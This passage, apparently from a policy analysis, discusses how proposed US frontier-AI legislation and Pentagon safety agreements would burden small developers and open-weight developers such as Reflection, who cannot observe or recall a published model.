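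Small developers face the fixed-cost problem that frontier developers avoid, though the $100 million threshold in S. 5601 would exempt most small developers. Gillibrand's June bill has no such threshold and would cover any supplier whose model the defense secretary designated as a frontier model. A small company whose model was designated would need simpler reports, or money for an audit, to stay in the market.

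For open-weight developers, the difficulty is technical. Once they publish a model, they have no weights to protect, but they cannot see how strangers use it or withdraw it if a test later finds a danger. They could accept testing before publication and report breaches of their own systems, but they could not keep a promise to report every dangerous use of the model. Reflection, an American startup that develops open-weight models, was among the eight companies in the May agreements, so at least one such developer is willing to work with the Pentagon. Whether these developers would accept a safety clause probably depends on whether it covers only what they can observe.
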